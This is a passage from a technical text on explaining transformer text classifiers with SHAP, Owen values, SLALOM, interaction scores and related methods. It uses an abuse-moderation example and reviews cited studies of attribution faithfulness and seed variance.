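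SHAP values depend on how training divided the contribution of insults between x and the text. If messages contain 0.1 insults on average, a message with one insult gets a marginal SHAP value for x of 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 in the first version and 0.45 in the second. The text's SHAP value is 1.35 higher in the second version. Both explanations are exact, and the two versions flag the same messages.

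The division does matter to an engineer responsible for the insult counter. If the counter broke and always returned zero, the log-odds for a message with one insult would fall by 2 in the first version and by 0.5 in the second. But a moderator can't learn from either SHAP value how much insults affect the decisions.

The size of h also doesn't measure how much the model depends on context. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) studies models that combine named concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail", with an unnamed side channel. In one example, the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts fully determine the answer, but a linear formula can't express the rule, so a model with a linear final layer needs the side channel to get it right. In a text classifier, h might similarly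 contain a joint effect of insults and exclamation marks that a more flexible g could have expressed. The problem remains open, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) still describes such a channel as "inscrutable" and "leak-prone".

### Features from outside the text

Now let x be the age of the sender's account. If a one-year-old account and a ten-year-old account send the same message, h is the same for both, and the predictions differ by exactly g(10) − g(1). The term 1.5x can't move into h, because h would then need two values for the same text. Only a constant can move between g and h, and that doesn't change the estimated effect of account age.

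This protection weakens when the text predicts the external feature. If new users often write "first post here", h can capture part of the effect of account age through such phrases, and the training data may contain few messages that separate the two effects. If the text always revealed the age, the training data could not determine how to divide the effect between h and the external feature. A developer can cause this by also writing the external fact into the text, as Burton and colleagues did with each animal's breed and region.

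Researchers who study how wording affects readers face the same obstacle. To measure the effect of politeness, they need polite and rude messages that are otherwise alike. But *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out that, given the whole text, the probability that it is polite is either 0 or 1. Holding the text fixed therefore leaves no variation in politeness to estimate an effect from. Statisticians call this a failure of overlap, or positivity.

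*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes holding only part of the text fixed, by removing information about the feature of interest from the text's embedding and controlling for what is left. In simulations with a known effect, this gave much less bias than controlling for the full embedding. However, the remaining bias is guaranteed to be small only if, after these controls, texts with and without the feature differ little in other relevant ways. This condition may be hard to meet for a property like tone, which affects the choice of many words.

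### Inputs that no message could produce

Software can change a text-derived feature without changing the text. For example, it can set the insult count for "You are an idiot" to zero, although that combination never occurs in real data. Marginal SHAP does this whenever it masks the insult count while the text is present.

The consequences depend on how the model receives the text. In a stacked model, the text is a single score, and a message can have an insult count of zero and a score of 0.90, as "Nobody would miss you" does. In a fusion model, the text is a vector of 768 numbers that probably reflects the word "idiot", and perhaps no message without an insult would produce that vector. The final layers learned nothing during training about that vector paired with an insult count of zero, so their output for the pair is arbitrary.

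*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes the same objection to shuffling the values of any feature that depends on others. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give examples of the impossible cases that shuffling can create, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, and include SHAP among the affected methods.

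One of their remedies is to predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the original range. This works for features that are merely correlated. But if the other inputs include the full text, the insult count can be predicted perfectly, which leaves no errors to shuffle. It and every other text-derived feature would then get an importance of zero, whatever g was. An analyst who keeps the text fixed therefore has to accept either impossible inputs or an importance that is always zero.

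Editing the message avoids this choice. The team could replace "idiot" with "plumber" and compare the two predictions. The difference depends only on f, so it is the same under every division between g and h. But it measures only the effect of that replacement in that sentence. The same replacement in "You are a genius, not an idiot" could have a very different effect.

### Political speeches and interviews

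Reyes (2026), in *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews*, tried to explain a BERT classifier with text-derived features. The corpus contained 537 speeches and 552 interviews given by American politicians between 1939 and 2023. Reyes took ten features from the linguistic literature: sentence length, word length, the number of adverbial clauses, and the frequencies of passives, content words, nominalizations (nouns such as "globalization"), personal pronouns, interjections, modal verbs and discourse markers such as "however".

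Reyes fitted a logistic regression to five of these features and fine-tuned BERT on two versions of the texts. The anonymized version replaced names, dates and amounts with placeholders such as "PERSON" and "DATE" to make BERT rely more on linguistic structure and less on topic.

| Classifier | Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on five features | 219 whole documents | 0.890 |
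| BERT, original text | 468 segments | 0.981 |
| BERT, anonymized text | 468 segments | 0.974 |

These figures suggest that a few readable features are enough to classify most of the documents, and that BERT hardly needs names to do the task. The two BERT models classified 459 and 456 segments correctly.

The difference between 0.890 and 0.981 doesn't measure the value of context, because other things differed too. The logistic regression classified whole documents of up to about 24,600 tokens, while BERT classified segments of about 500, so the test sets were different. The regression also lacked most of the vocabulary. Reyes doesn't report keeping all segments of a document together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so BERT may have trained on other parts of its test documents.

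Such familiarity can account for most of a transformer's lead. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers trained DistilBERT and a logistic regression on word and phrase counts to recognise articles from unreliable news sources. With a random split, DistilBERT's accuracy was 91.3% and the logistic regression's was 83.8%. When no source appeared in both the training and test data, the accuracies were 75.4% and 74.5%.

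The choice of features also limits what the study can explain. Sentence length and the number of content words had a correlation of 0.95 in speeches and 0.98 in interviews, partly because Reyes counted content words per sentence and longer sentences have room for more. Reyes dropped both as redundant, along with adverbial clauses. Reyes also dropped passives, because SHAP assigns values to single tokens and a passive spans several, and word length, because BERT's way of splitting words already reflects it. Reyes kept modal verbs in the regression but left them out of the SHAP analysis because English has only nine. With only four of the ten features remaining, the analysis could not show whether BERT depends heavily on sentence length or passives.

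For the four that remained, Reyes computed SHAP values for the tokens in the test segments, matched the tokens to word lists, and averaged the absolute values for each feature. Statistical tests then compared the averages for speeches with those for interviews:

| Feature | p-value, original text | p-value, anonymized text |
|---|---|---|
| Nominalizations | < 0.001 | 0.516 |
| Discourse markers | < 0.001 | 0.971 |
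| Personal pronouns | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| Interjections | 0.008 | 0.277 |

Three of the four differences lost significance after anonymization, and the fourth, in personal pronouns, is doubtful. Reyes mentions a Bonferroni correction, which for four tests lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Unless the reported p-values already include this correction, the pronoun difference isn't significant either.

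Reyes concludes that the second model is less sensitive to these features and may rely on more abstract cues. The tests can't support this because they compare speeches with interviews, and a feature could strongly influence both classes without showing a difference between them. The average attributions, which appear to be logarithms, rose in seven of eight cases after anonymization. If they are natural logarithms, the average attribution to nominalizations in speeches rose by about 80%. SHAP values from two separately trained models aren't strictly comparable, but these averages don't suggest that the second model is less sensitive to the features.

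Even the significant results are hard to interpret as effects of the features. "Like", "now" and "well" are on the lists of both discourse markers and interjections, so the same token could count towards either. The SHAP value of "well" may also depend on whether a question comes before it. Adding that value to a total for interjections would then make an effect of context look like an effect of frequency.

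The anonymized model may also still rely on topics. Its highest-scoring tokens for speeches included "contra" and "ceptive", presumably two pieces of "contraceptive". Reyes interprets such fragments as a shift towards shorter word pieces, but the change in token length was not significant (p = 0.325).

Reyes fitted the logistic regression to the human labels, so its accuracy does not precisely measure its fidelity to BERT. Fitting it instead to BERT's predictions on the same segments would have been a fairly easy, direct test of how much of BERT's behaviour the features could reproduce.

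### What correlated features are good for

A feature that correlates with the predictions can help forecast them, whether or not the transformer computes anything like it. Hemenway and Wolfe's forests reproduced DeBERTa's scores closely enough to estimate how a similar batch of essays would score, but the forecasts could fail if the writing changed. The most important feature in all six forests was "cohesion strength", which combines the number of sentences with the overlap in words between neighbouring ones. If teachers told pupils to repeat words from one sentence to the next, the forests would probably predict higher scores, but DeBERTa might not give them.

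Correlations can also show where to look for faults. Hemenway and Wolfe matched their features to the scoring guides for two writing traits. For Expression, features that matched the guide accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance of the top 15 features. For Conventions, the grammar trait, they accounted for only 12% to 18%. One researcher did the matching, and it may have been incomplete. Hemenway and Wolfe treat the low figure as a reason to investigate the Conventions models, not as proof that they are invalid, which seems right.

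The reply fails when the question is which information the model uses. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a significant coefficient even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* objects that correlated variables can be important in an explanation model without being important in the original model.

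A surrogate can also leave out features that the classifier uses. *How do I fool you?* (2019) built a classifier that used race and gender, then produced high-fidelity explanations of it that mentioned neither. One of these explanations relied on features that experts wanted such a model to use. A moderation team therefore can't use a surrogate with no dialect feature to show that its classifier ignores a sender's dialect, however high the surrogate's fidelity.

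## Attributing predictions to words, and why context resists it

Instead of hand-crafted features, SHAP can treat the words of a message as the players. If the software hides "idiot" and runs the transformer again, the change in output comes from the transformer itself, so the method needs no surrogate. The result is usually a copy of the message with each word shaded by its SHAP value. These values reflect context better than an insult count does, because the same word can receive different values in different messages. But a word's value doesn't show which other words it depended on, and it also depends on how the software hides words.

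### From word pieces to words

BERT receives word pieces, so these are the natural players. To hide one, the shap package replaces it with a mask token, the placeholder that BERT was trained to fill in during pretraining. The package's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* does this with a version of DistilBERT that classifies film reviews. The log-odds of a positive review are 5.16 for "I like this movie." and 0.60 when mask tokens replace "like" and "this".

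Each token can be either present or masked, so a text of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ possible combinations. For text, the SHAP package therefore uses the partition explainer by default. It arranges neighbouring tokens in a tree, with small groups inside larger ones, and divides the credit from the top down. According to SHAP's documentation, with a balanced tree the number of steps in the exact calculation grows only with the square of the number of tokens, which is on the order of 10,000 steps for 100 tokens.

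The partition explainer returns Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. Owen values average only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. Suppose a message contains "idiot", "moron" and "clown", and whichever word is added first raises the log-odds by 3, while the others add nothing. Each word comes first in a third of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1. If the explainer's tree pairs "idiot" with "moron", only four orders remain, and "clown" comes first in two of them. Its Owen value is 1.5, and the other two words get 0.75 each. If the tree paired "moron" with "clown" instead, "idiot" would get 1.5. The same rule applies at each level of a tree with several levels, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* mentions "Winter values" as another name for the result.

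The documentation presents the grouping as an advantage, because each group receives the credit it would have had as a single player. That seems sensible for a name such as "Star Trek", whose parts mean little separately, but less so for "Nobody in this office would ever miss you", where the meaning depends on combining "Nobody" with "miss", which are far apart. The grouping makes no difference for linear models, but transformers aren't linear, so part of the shading in a text comes from the grouping tree.

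Readers want values for whole words, so the values of word pieces have to be combined. In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) map the SHAP values of word pieces back to whole words to explain a model that screens recorded speech for cognitive impairment. Adding the values of a word's pieces preserves local accuracy, so the word values still sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) average the pieces' scores instead. A word whose pieces score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.8 by adding and 0.27 by averaging. Averaging makes rare words look weaker, because BERT splits them into more pieces.

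Word-level values can help a developer find out why a classifier made a mistake. The first review in the SHAP tutorial contains complaints about "cheap cardboard sets" and "stilted dialogues", yet the classifier gives it a 92% probability of being positive. The two largest SHAP values belong to passages containing the word "good". One is the phrase "it is to good", with a joint value of 1.45, from a sarcastic comparison between the film and good science fiction on television. The other "good", with a value of 1.42, is in a remark about people who like a different series. These values show that praise for other programmes pushed the prediction up, but not why the surrounding words failed to cancel it.

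### TransSHAP and a study of German news

In 2021 the KernelSHAP software took a table of numbers as input and did not support models that split words into pieces. *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) presented a workaround called TransSHAP. It splits a text into words and gives each distinct word a number, so that KernelSHAP can treat the text as a row in a table. KernelSHAP changes some of the entries, TransSHAP turns the numbers back into words, and BERT's tokenizer then cuts the words into pieces. KernelSHAP therefore assigns values to whole words, so there are no values for word pieces to add up afterwards.

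Kokalj and colleagues tried TransSHAP on a sentiment classifier for tweets. In their survey, 38 people compared its charts with those of SHAP and LIME, another method based on changing the input. LIME ranked first overall with 54% of the votes, followed by TransSHAP with 40% and SHAP with 6%. The survey was about how the charts look, so it isn't evidence about how faithful the explanations are to the classifier.

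In *Linguistic Features in German BERT*, Beyer and Frassinelli (2025) used TransSHAP to examine which kinds of words a classifier relies on. Their corpus contains 3,642 articles from the newspaper *Die Tageszeitung*, in which linguists had already marked parts of speech, inflection and sentence structure. They split the articles into 6,674 chunks of about 500 tokens and fine-tuned a German BERT to sort them into eight topics. The model's average F1 score was 0.72, and its accuracy ranged from 59% on the environment to 90% on sport.

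Beyer and Frassinelli then kept the top 10% of tokens with positive SHAP values from the correctly classified chunks. For each topic, they compared the grammatical make-up of these tokens with that of all tokens in the topic. Names were over-represented in every topic except the environment, the smallest class. Numerals were over-represented in politics, foreign conflicts, the economy and crime. In politics and foreign conflicts, nouns in the nominative case, which marks subjects, were over-represented, and nouns in the accusative, which marks most objects, were under-represented. German often uses the same form for both cases, so they suggest that the noun's role in the sentence matters more than its ending.

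This design avoids a problem in Reyes's study of political speeches, because it compares important words with the text they come from. However, Beyer and Frassinelli call under-represented categories "negative predictors", even though they had discarded all tokens with negative SHAP values. A category is under-represented if it rarely reaches the top 10%, which doesn't mean that it lowers the prediction.

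Beyer and Frassinelli's most interesting result is that important words are grammatically linked to each other more often than chance would predict. In a dependency analysis, each word attaches to another word that governs it, as an adjective attaches to its noun. The governing word was also important for 5,360 of the important tokens, compared with about 1,392 expected if the important tokens had been scattered at random. They take this as a sign that the model considers words in small syntactic clusters. But the pattern could also arise because linked words often belong to the same name or set phrase. A footballer's first name and surname, for example, could each indicate sport without the model combining them. SHAP gives each word its own total, so high values for both words can't distinguish these cases.

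### Texts that nobody would write

With "like" and "this" masked, the tutorial's sentence contains only a pronoun, two mask tokens and the word "movie". During BERT's pretraining, only a small share of each text was masked, and the texts used for fine-tuning normally contain no mask tokens. SHAP needs the classifier's output for sets of unmasked words of every size, including the empty set, where the whole review is masked. Nothing in training determined what the classifier should return for that input. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, warn that a model may behave erratically on such inputs, which would make the explanation unfaithful.

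The choice of placeholder can matter a great deal. The tutorial also replaces "like this" with a single ellipsis:

| Text | Log-odds of positive | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I like this movie. | 5.16 | 99.4% |
| "like" and "this" replaced by two mask tokens | 0.60 | 64.6% |
| "like this" replaced by an ellipsis | 4.22 | 98.5% |

Hiding the same two words lowers the log-odds by 4.56 in one case and by 0.94 in the other. The ellipsis is at least something people type, but a 98.5% probability for "I ...movie." is hardly a neutral starting point. Both figures accurately describe how the classifier responds to a particular odd input, but neither is obviously the effect of "like this".

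TransSHAP has a similar problem because it replaces hidden words with random ones. Kokalj and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting sentences may be ungrammatical or unintelligible. They planned to have a language model propose replacements that fit the sentence, and Jumelet and Zuidema cite earlier work that used BERT for this. Such replacements make the texts more natural, but they treat absent features conditionally, which has a known side effect. In "You are an absolute idiot", a language model would often replace "idiot" with another insult. Hiding "idiot" would then change the prediction little, and "absolute" would receive some of the credit that belongs to "idiot".

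### Deletion tests

To check whether a ranking of words is faithful, researchers usually delete the top-ranked words and measure how far the prediction falls. For a text x with predicted probability p(x), the score after K steps is

deletion score = (1/K) × Σ [ p(x) − p(x without its k top-ranked words) ], for k = 1 to K

Suppose the classifier gives a message a 90% probability of abuse, and removing the top one, two and three words lowers this to 50%, 30% and 20%. The falls are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the score, which is their average, is 0.57. A ranking that started with words that hardly matter would score lower. The insertion test instead starts with an empty text, adds the top-ranked words first and averages the remaining distance to the full prediction, so a lower score is better.

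Both tests use only the ranking of the words by SHAP value, so multiplying every value by ten would not change the scores. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) notes that different tests often give conflicting results, and separates tests of this kind from tests that use the values themselves, for example by correlating the summed values of the removed words with the change in output. But a correlation would also miss the factor of ten. Checking whether a SHAP value of 2 corresponds to a change of 2 requires predicting the change and measuring the error.

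Deletion tests also run the classifier on damaged texts. A large fall in the classifier's score may mean that the deleted word was important, or that the classifier handles the gap badly. An explanation method that hides words in the same way as the test has an advantage, because both measure how the classifier responds to the same kind of damage.

### Why attention does not add up

Better placeholders would not remove a difficulty that comes from attention itself. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, consider models that give each word a weight and add the weights up:

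F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

In an additive model, the log-odds are the sum of a constant and a weight for each word, which may depend on the word's position but not on the other words. A simplified transformer provably can't represent such a model, apart from trivial cases.

The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "idiot", "idiot idiot" and "idiot idiot idiot". Without position vectors, all k copies enter the first layer as the same vector. Their attention scores are therefore equal, and the softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/k. Their value vectors are also the same, say v, so the output of attention is

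(1/k) × v + … + (1/k) × v = v

The rest of the layer receives v and the word's original vector, neither of which depends on the number of copies, so its output is the same for one copy as for twenty. The next layer therefore also receives identical vectors, and the same argument applies to every layer through the last. In an additive model, by contrast, adding the j-th copy changes the log-odds by wⱼ("idiot"). The transformer can match an additive model only if that weight is zero for every word at every position after the first. The only additive functions it can represent are therefore constant functions and functions that depend only on the first word.

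The simplification matters because real transformers use position vectors, which make the copies different. Leemann and colleagues argue that this changes little in practice. To recover a sum from an average, the layers after attention would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, but their capacity is limited and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. This makes exact additivity unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since a simple rule can cover a huge number of texts without storing each one.

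BERT's classification token is another complication, because the proof treats it like any other token. With it in front, the tokens are no longer all identical. If it had the same attention score as each copy of "idiot", the copies would together receive 1/2 of the weight when there is one, 2/3 when there are two and 3/4 when there are three. The output could then change with each added copy, though by less each time. The evidence for BERT as people use it therefore comes from experiments, which Leemann and colleagues ran on standard models with position vectors and, for BERT, the classification token.

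The first experiment used an invented language of ten words in which the true log-odds were a sum of word scores. "Perfect" added 1.5, "worst" subtracted 1.5, and words such as "movie" added nothing. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 were trained on random sequences averaging 15 words and tested on repetitions of "perfect". Ordinary neural networks without attention learned that the log-odds should keep rising. The transformers returned almost the same value for any number of repetitions, however many layers they had. This is a harsh test because long runs of "perfect" were practically absent from the training data, but the ordinary networks passed it after training on the same data.

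A BERT model with four layers shows the pattern in miniature. The additive model in this table has weights chosen to fit the first four rows:

| Text | BERT's log-odds | Additive model | Average of the words' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

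The additive model can fit the second row only by giving "perfect" a weight of zero in second position, but then "perfect" cannot cancel "worst". A plain average gets all five rows nearly right.

Leemann and colleagues also computed SHAP values for repetitions of "perfect", and found them too high for short sequences and too low for long ones, compared with the true weight of 1.5. The values therefore fail to recover the rule behind the data, which a scientist might want to know, but they are not wrong as a description of the transformer. If the output is 2.5 above the baseline whether there is one "perfect" or five, it is fair to assign 2.5 to a single copy and 0.5 to each of five.

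### A value and an importance for each word

As a replacement for additive surrogates, Leemann and colleagues propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each word t two numbers, a value v(t) and an importance s(t), and takes a weighted average:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = α₁ v(t₁) + … + αₙ v(tₙ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / [ exp(s(t₁)) + … + exp(s(tₙ)) ]

A word's value is the log-odds it would produce alone, and its importance determines how much weight that value gets in the average when other words are present. Adding the same constant to every importance doesn't change the prediction, so their sum must be fixed, for example at zero, to determine the importances uniquely. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so it is mildly positive on its own, but almost any other word outweighs it.

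If a model follows this formula exactly, 2V − 1 runs are enough to recover both numbers for each of V different words. Running each word alone gives its value, and running it with a reference word of a different value gives its relative importance. Real models follow the formula only roughly, and this minimal procedure is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to thousands of outputs. A fast version of the fit uses random pairs of words from the text, and a slower version, meant to be more accurate, uses copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted.

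On the invented language, SLALOM matched the transformers better than an additive surrogate did for every architecture and depth. With a 12-layer BERT, its mean squared error was 0.19, compared with 0.45 for a linear model on word counts. With a one-layer GPT-2, the errors were much closer, at 0.17 and 0.20.

On real reviews, Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in the output. The slower version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. SHAP, LIME and the other additive methods had similar, larger errors. Some of SLALOM's advantage may come from its fitting data, because the slower version was fitted to texts with a few deleted tokens, like those in the test, while KernelSHAP has to fit token sets of all sizes. A linear surrogate fitted to the same small deletions would have shown how much of the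 improvement is due to SLALOM's formula.

The deletion and insertion tests tell a different story. To rank words, SLALOM needs one score per word, and Leemann and colleagues use v × exp(s). The averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 were:

| Test | SLALOM, slower version | SLALOM, fast version | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, insertion (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.094 |
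| Film reviews, deletion (higher is better) | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.731 |
| Restaurant reviews, insertion (lower is better) | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Restaurant reviews, deletion (higher is better) | 0.687 | 0.801 | 0.854 | 0.663 |

One caption in the paper labels the figures in the first row as deletion results, but the text describes an insertion test, in which lower scores are better. SHAP ties with the slower version of SLALOM on film reviews and does better than both versions on restaurant reviews. SLALOM's main practical advantage in ranking is speed. With 5,000 samples, explaining one text took 2.0 seconds with the fast version, 3.8 with the slower one and 11.6 with SHAP.

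SLALOM's rankings might improve with a better single score. Leemann and colleagues derive v × exp(s) as the effect of slightly increasing a word's presence. In their own intermediate steps, however, that effect is proportional to (v − F) × exp(s), where F is the log-odds of the whole text. The two scores agree only when F is close to zero. In a glowing review with log-odds of 4, a word with a value of 1 lowers the average, but its v × exp(s) score is still positive.

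The results suggest that SHAP is decent at finding the words a transformer responds to most, but poor at predicting how the output would change without them. A moderator can use the ranking to decide where to look in a long message. A developer should not read the SHAP value of "idiot" as how much the log-odds would fall if the word were removed. The same caution applied to the insult count in the running example, but attention makes this reading especially unreliable for words.

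Later work has found that the softmax is also a source of error in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output score backwards through the network to the tokens, which takes a fraction of a second. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP scores with the effect of leaving out one token at a time. On a standard set of film review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 with a version of LRP designed for attention, and 0.52 when the calculation bypassed the softmax. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. Even 0.52 is modest agreement for two methods that both aim to measure how much a token matters.

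### What interaction scores add

SLALOM models how attention is divided among words, but not word order. It gives "You are an idiot, not a genius" and "You are a genius, not an idiot" the same output because both contain the same words. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases and clauses, and negation is the simplest example of this gap.

Take "You are not an idiot" and "You are not a genius", and let only "not" and the noun be players, while the other words stay in place. These are invented log-odds of abuse:

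| Words present | You are not an idiot | You are not a genius |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −2 |
| "not" only | −2 | −2 |
| Noun only | 2 | −4 |
| Both | −1 | 1 |

In the first message, "not" adds 0 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −1.5. The interaction score for the pair, like the one for L and T in the running example, is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave over:

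interaction = v(both) − v("not" only) − v(noun only) + v(neither)

| | You are not an idiot | You are not a genius |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of "not" | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| SHAP value of the noun | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" alone | 0 | 0 |
| Noun alone | 4 | −2 |
| Interaction | −3 | 5 |

The SHAP values make "genius" look slightly abusive, and make "not" look like an insult in one message and a kindness in the other. The interaction scores are clearer. "Not" has no effect alone, "genius" is friendly alone, and the combination makes the second message hostile. SHAP splits the combination's score of 5 equally between the two words, which turns the −2 for "genius" into 0.5. Jumelet and Zuidema describe this as lumping interactions together, so that a reader can't tell whether a large value belongs to a word or to its neighbours.

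The same numbers show why SLALOM can't represent negation with one set of scores. Adding a word to a weighted average always pulls the result towards that word's value, so "not" would need a value of −1 or less to move the first message from 2 to −1, but a value of 1 or more to move the second from −4 to 1. Fitting SLALOM separately to each message would avoid this conflict, but "not" would then have two unrelated values and no stated reason for the difference.

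The number of interaction scores grows quickly with text length. A message of 20 words has 190 pairs, and a chunk of 500 tokens, like those in the German study, has 124,750. Pairs may also not be enough, since "not exactly a genius" depends on three words. And each score still describes only one message. A reader might see a strong link between "not" and "idiot" in a hundred messages, but would have to infer from them that the model reverses insults after "not".

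It is also hard to know which interaction method to trust. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small neural networks on artificial languages until they made no mistakes. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical, so a network with perfect accuracy has to compare them, and a faithful method should report a strong interaction between them. Some methods recovered the rules under particular settings, including particular replacements for missing symbols, but the quality varied a lot. Success on the artificial languages also didn't reliably predict which method would do well on a large language model that judged whether English sentences were acceptable. For an ordinary classifier, where nobody knows the true rules, a team has little evidence for choosing a method.

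### Equally accurate models with different explanations

All these methods explain one trained model. Fine-tuning is partly random, so a second run with the same data and settings gives a slightly different model. To examine how much the explanations change, Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times to tell opinion pieces from news reports. They used 8,000 articles from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. Only the random seed differed between runs. It determined the starting weights of the classification layers, the order of the training texts and which units were temporarily switched off during training.

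The models' accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. To avoid comparing good models with bad ones, the researchers also looked at the 100 most accurate, which scored between 95.4% and 96.6%. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32), so there was no reason to prefer any of the 100 for its accuracy.

They then took two short news texts that the models classified in the same way, and used a form of LRP to compute an explanation from each model. For the 100 most accurate models, the correlation between explanations was 0.15 on one text and 0.42 on the other, where 1 would mean that every seed led to the same explanation. For a passage about a parliamentary motion, the explanations from two seeds gave most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. The explanation from a third gave most weight to the political actors, such as "gouvernement" and "l'Union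 européenne". Readers who saw only one of these explanations would form quite different ideas of how the classifier recognises news, depending on which one they saw.

The study's correlations come from two texts of about 50 tokens each, and from one explanation method. Since LRP has trouble with the softmax, some of the variation could come from LRP and not from the models. Burton and Al Moubayed's test with SHAP on fake job advertisements seems more reassuring, but it only checks for systematic differences between versions. A linear classifier could hardly distinguish the SHAP values produced by two seeds. The values would also be hard to distinguish if each new seed reshuffled the importance of words at random within every text, even though the explanations of any given text would then disagree.

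Several models can reach the same answer in different ways, and each explanation may be right about its own model, so Bogaert and colleagues don't conclude that the explanations are false. They recommend reporting how explanations vary across seeds instead of showing just one. This takes a lot of computing time, since explaining 1,000 articles took about four minutes per model and every extra seed needs its own fine-tuning. A moderation team needs only one model to explain why that model flagged a message. But if the team wants to learn what abusive messages have in common, a word that matters under only a few seeds is weak evidence.

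They also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as negation words, numbers and first-person pronouns. It always converged to the same solution and so gave the same explanation, but its accuracy was 88.9%. Adding features suggested by CamemBERT's explanations made it more accurate, though still less accurate than CamemBERT. Unstable word scores can therefore still suggest features for a simpler model, because researchers can test those features on labelled texts.

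## What readers wrongly conclude from these explanations

A correct SHAP chart can still mislead people who use it to answer a question it doesn't address. Suppose the moderation team publishes its chart for "You are an idiot!!!", with bars of 2.25 for the transformer score (T), 0.75 for listed insults (L) and 0.5 for exclamation marks (E). Readers may draw conclusions that are sometimes true but don't follow from the chart. A developer may take the longest bar to be the classifier's reason. The sender may assume that the message would have got through without the insult. An auditor who finds no bar for dialect may conclude that the classifier ignores dialect, and a manager may approve the system because the chart looks sensible.

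### Taking the top feature for the reason

Developers often use explanations to find out why a model made a mistake, so they start with the highest-ranked input. Here that is T. The ranking is accurate, but knowing that the text got a high score doesn't help the developer fix anything. If the team shows only the hand-crafted features, L comes first. Masking L alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so a developer who takes L as the reason could spend a week improving the insult list without changing this decision. If the chart comes from a surrogate for a transformer that never receives L, the top feature isn't one of the model's inputs.

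The inference is safer when the final classifier adds up a separate effect for each input. Under marginal masking, each bar then equals the input's effect at its actual value minus its average effect, regardless of the other inputs. Classifiers made of many trees usually don't combine inputs this way.

Readers can draw the same conclusion from charts of single words. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to flag toxic comments, using 20,000 reader comments from news sites, and tested it on 4,000 others. It classified 94% of them correctly, but a classifier that never flagged anything would have reached 92%, and RoBERTa missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments. They examined correct and incorrect predictions with SHAP and with Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually turns a blank input into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token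 along the way.

Dhara and Sheth conclude from SHAP values that the classifier relies too much on isolated trigger words. When the classifier correctly flagged a comment, a few explicit insults received most of the credit. In false alarms, such as a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton, the credit also went to a few loaded words. In toxic comments that the classifier missed, the attributions were weak and scattered. Dhara and Sheth may be right, but a SHAP value can't show that a word acted in isolation, because it includes the word's share of every interaction with other words. The classifier could have responded to the sarcasm as a whole, and much of that effect could have been assigned to the most loaded words. Moderators also can't use concentrated values to identify false alarms, since correct flags produced them too.

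They also report that Integrated Gradients spread attribution over more tokens than SHAP did. Their printed examples don't allow a direct comparison, because the SHAP values are for two comments that the classifier flagged and the Integrated Gradients values are for a harmless one, in which "away", "war" and "to" ranked highest.

### Expecting a change in the feature to change the decision

People subject to a decision usually want to know what they could have done differently, which researchers call algorithmic recourse. The sender of "You are an idiot!!!" might remove the exclamation marks, but the classifier would probably still flag the message. Replacing "idiot" with a milder word would change both L and T, and the chart doesn't show what score the transformer would give the new text.

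Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some models SHAP values don't help at all with such questions. Their results cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

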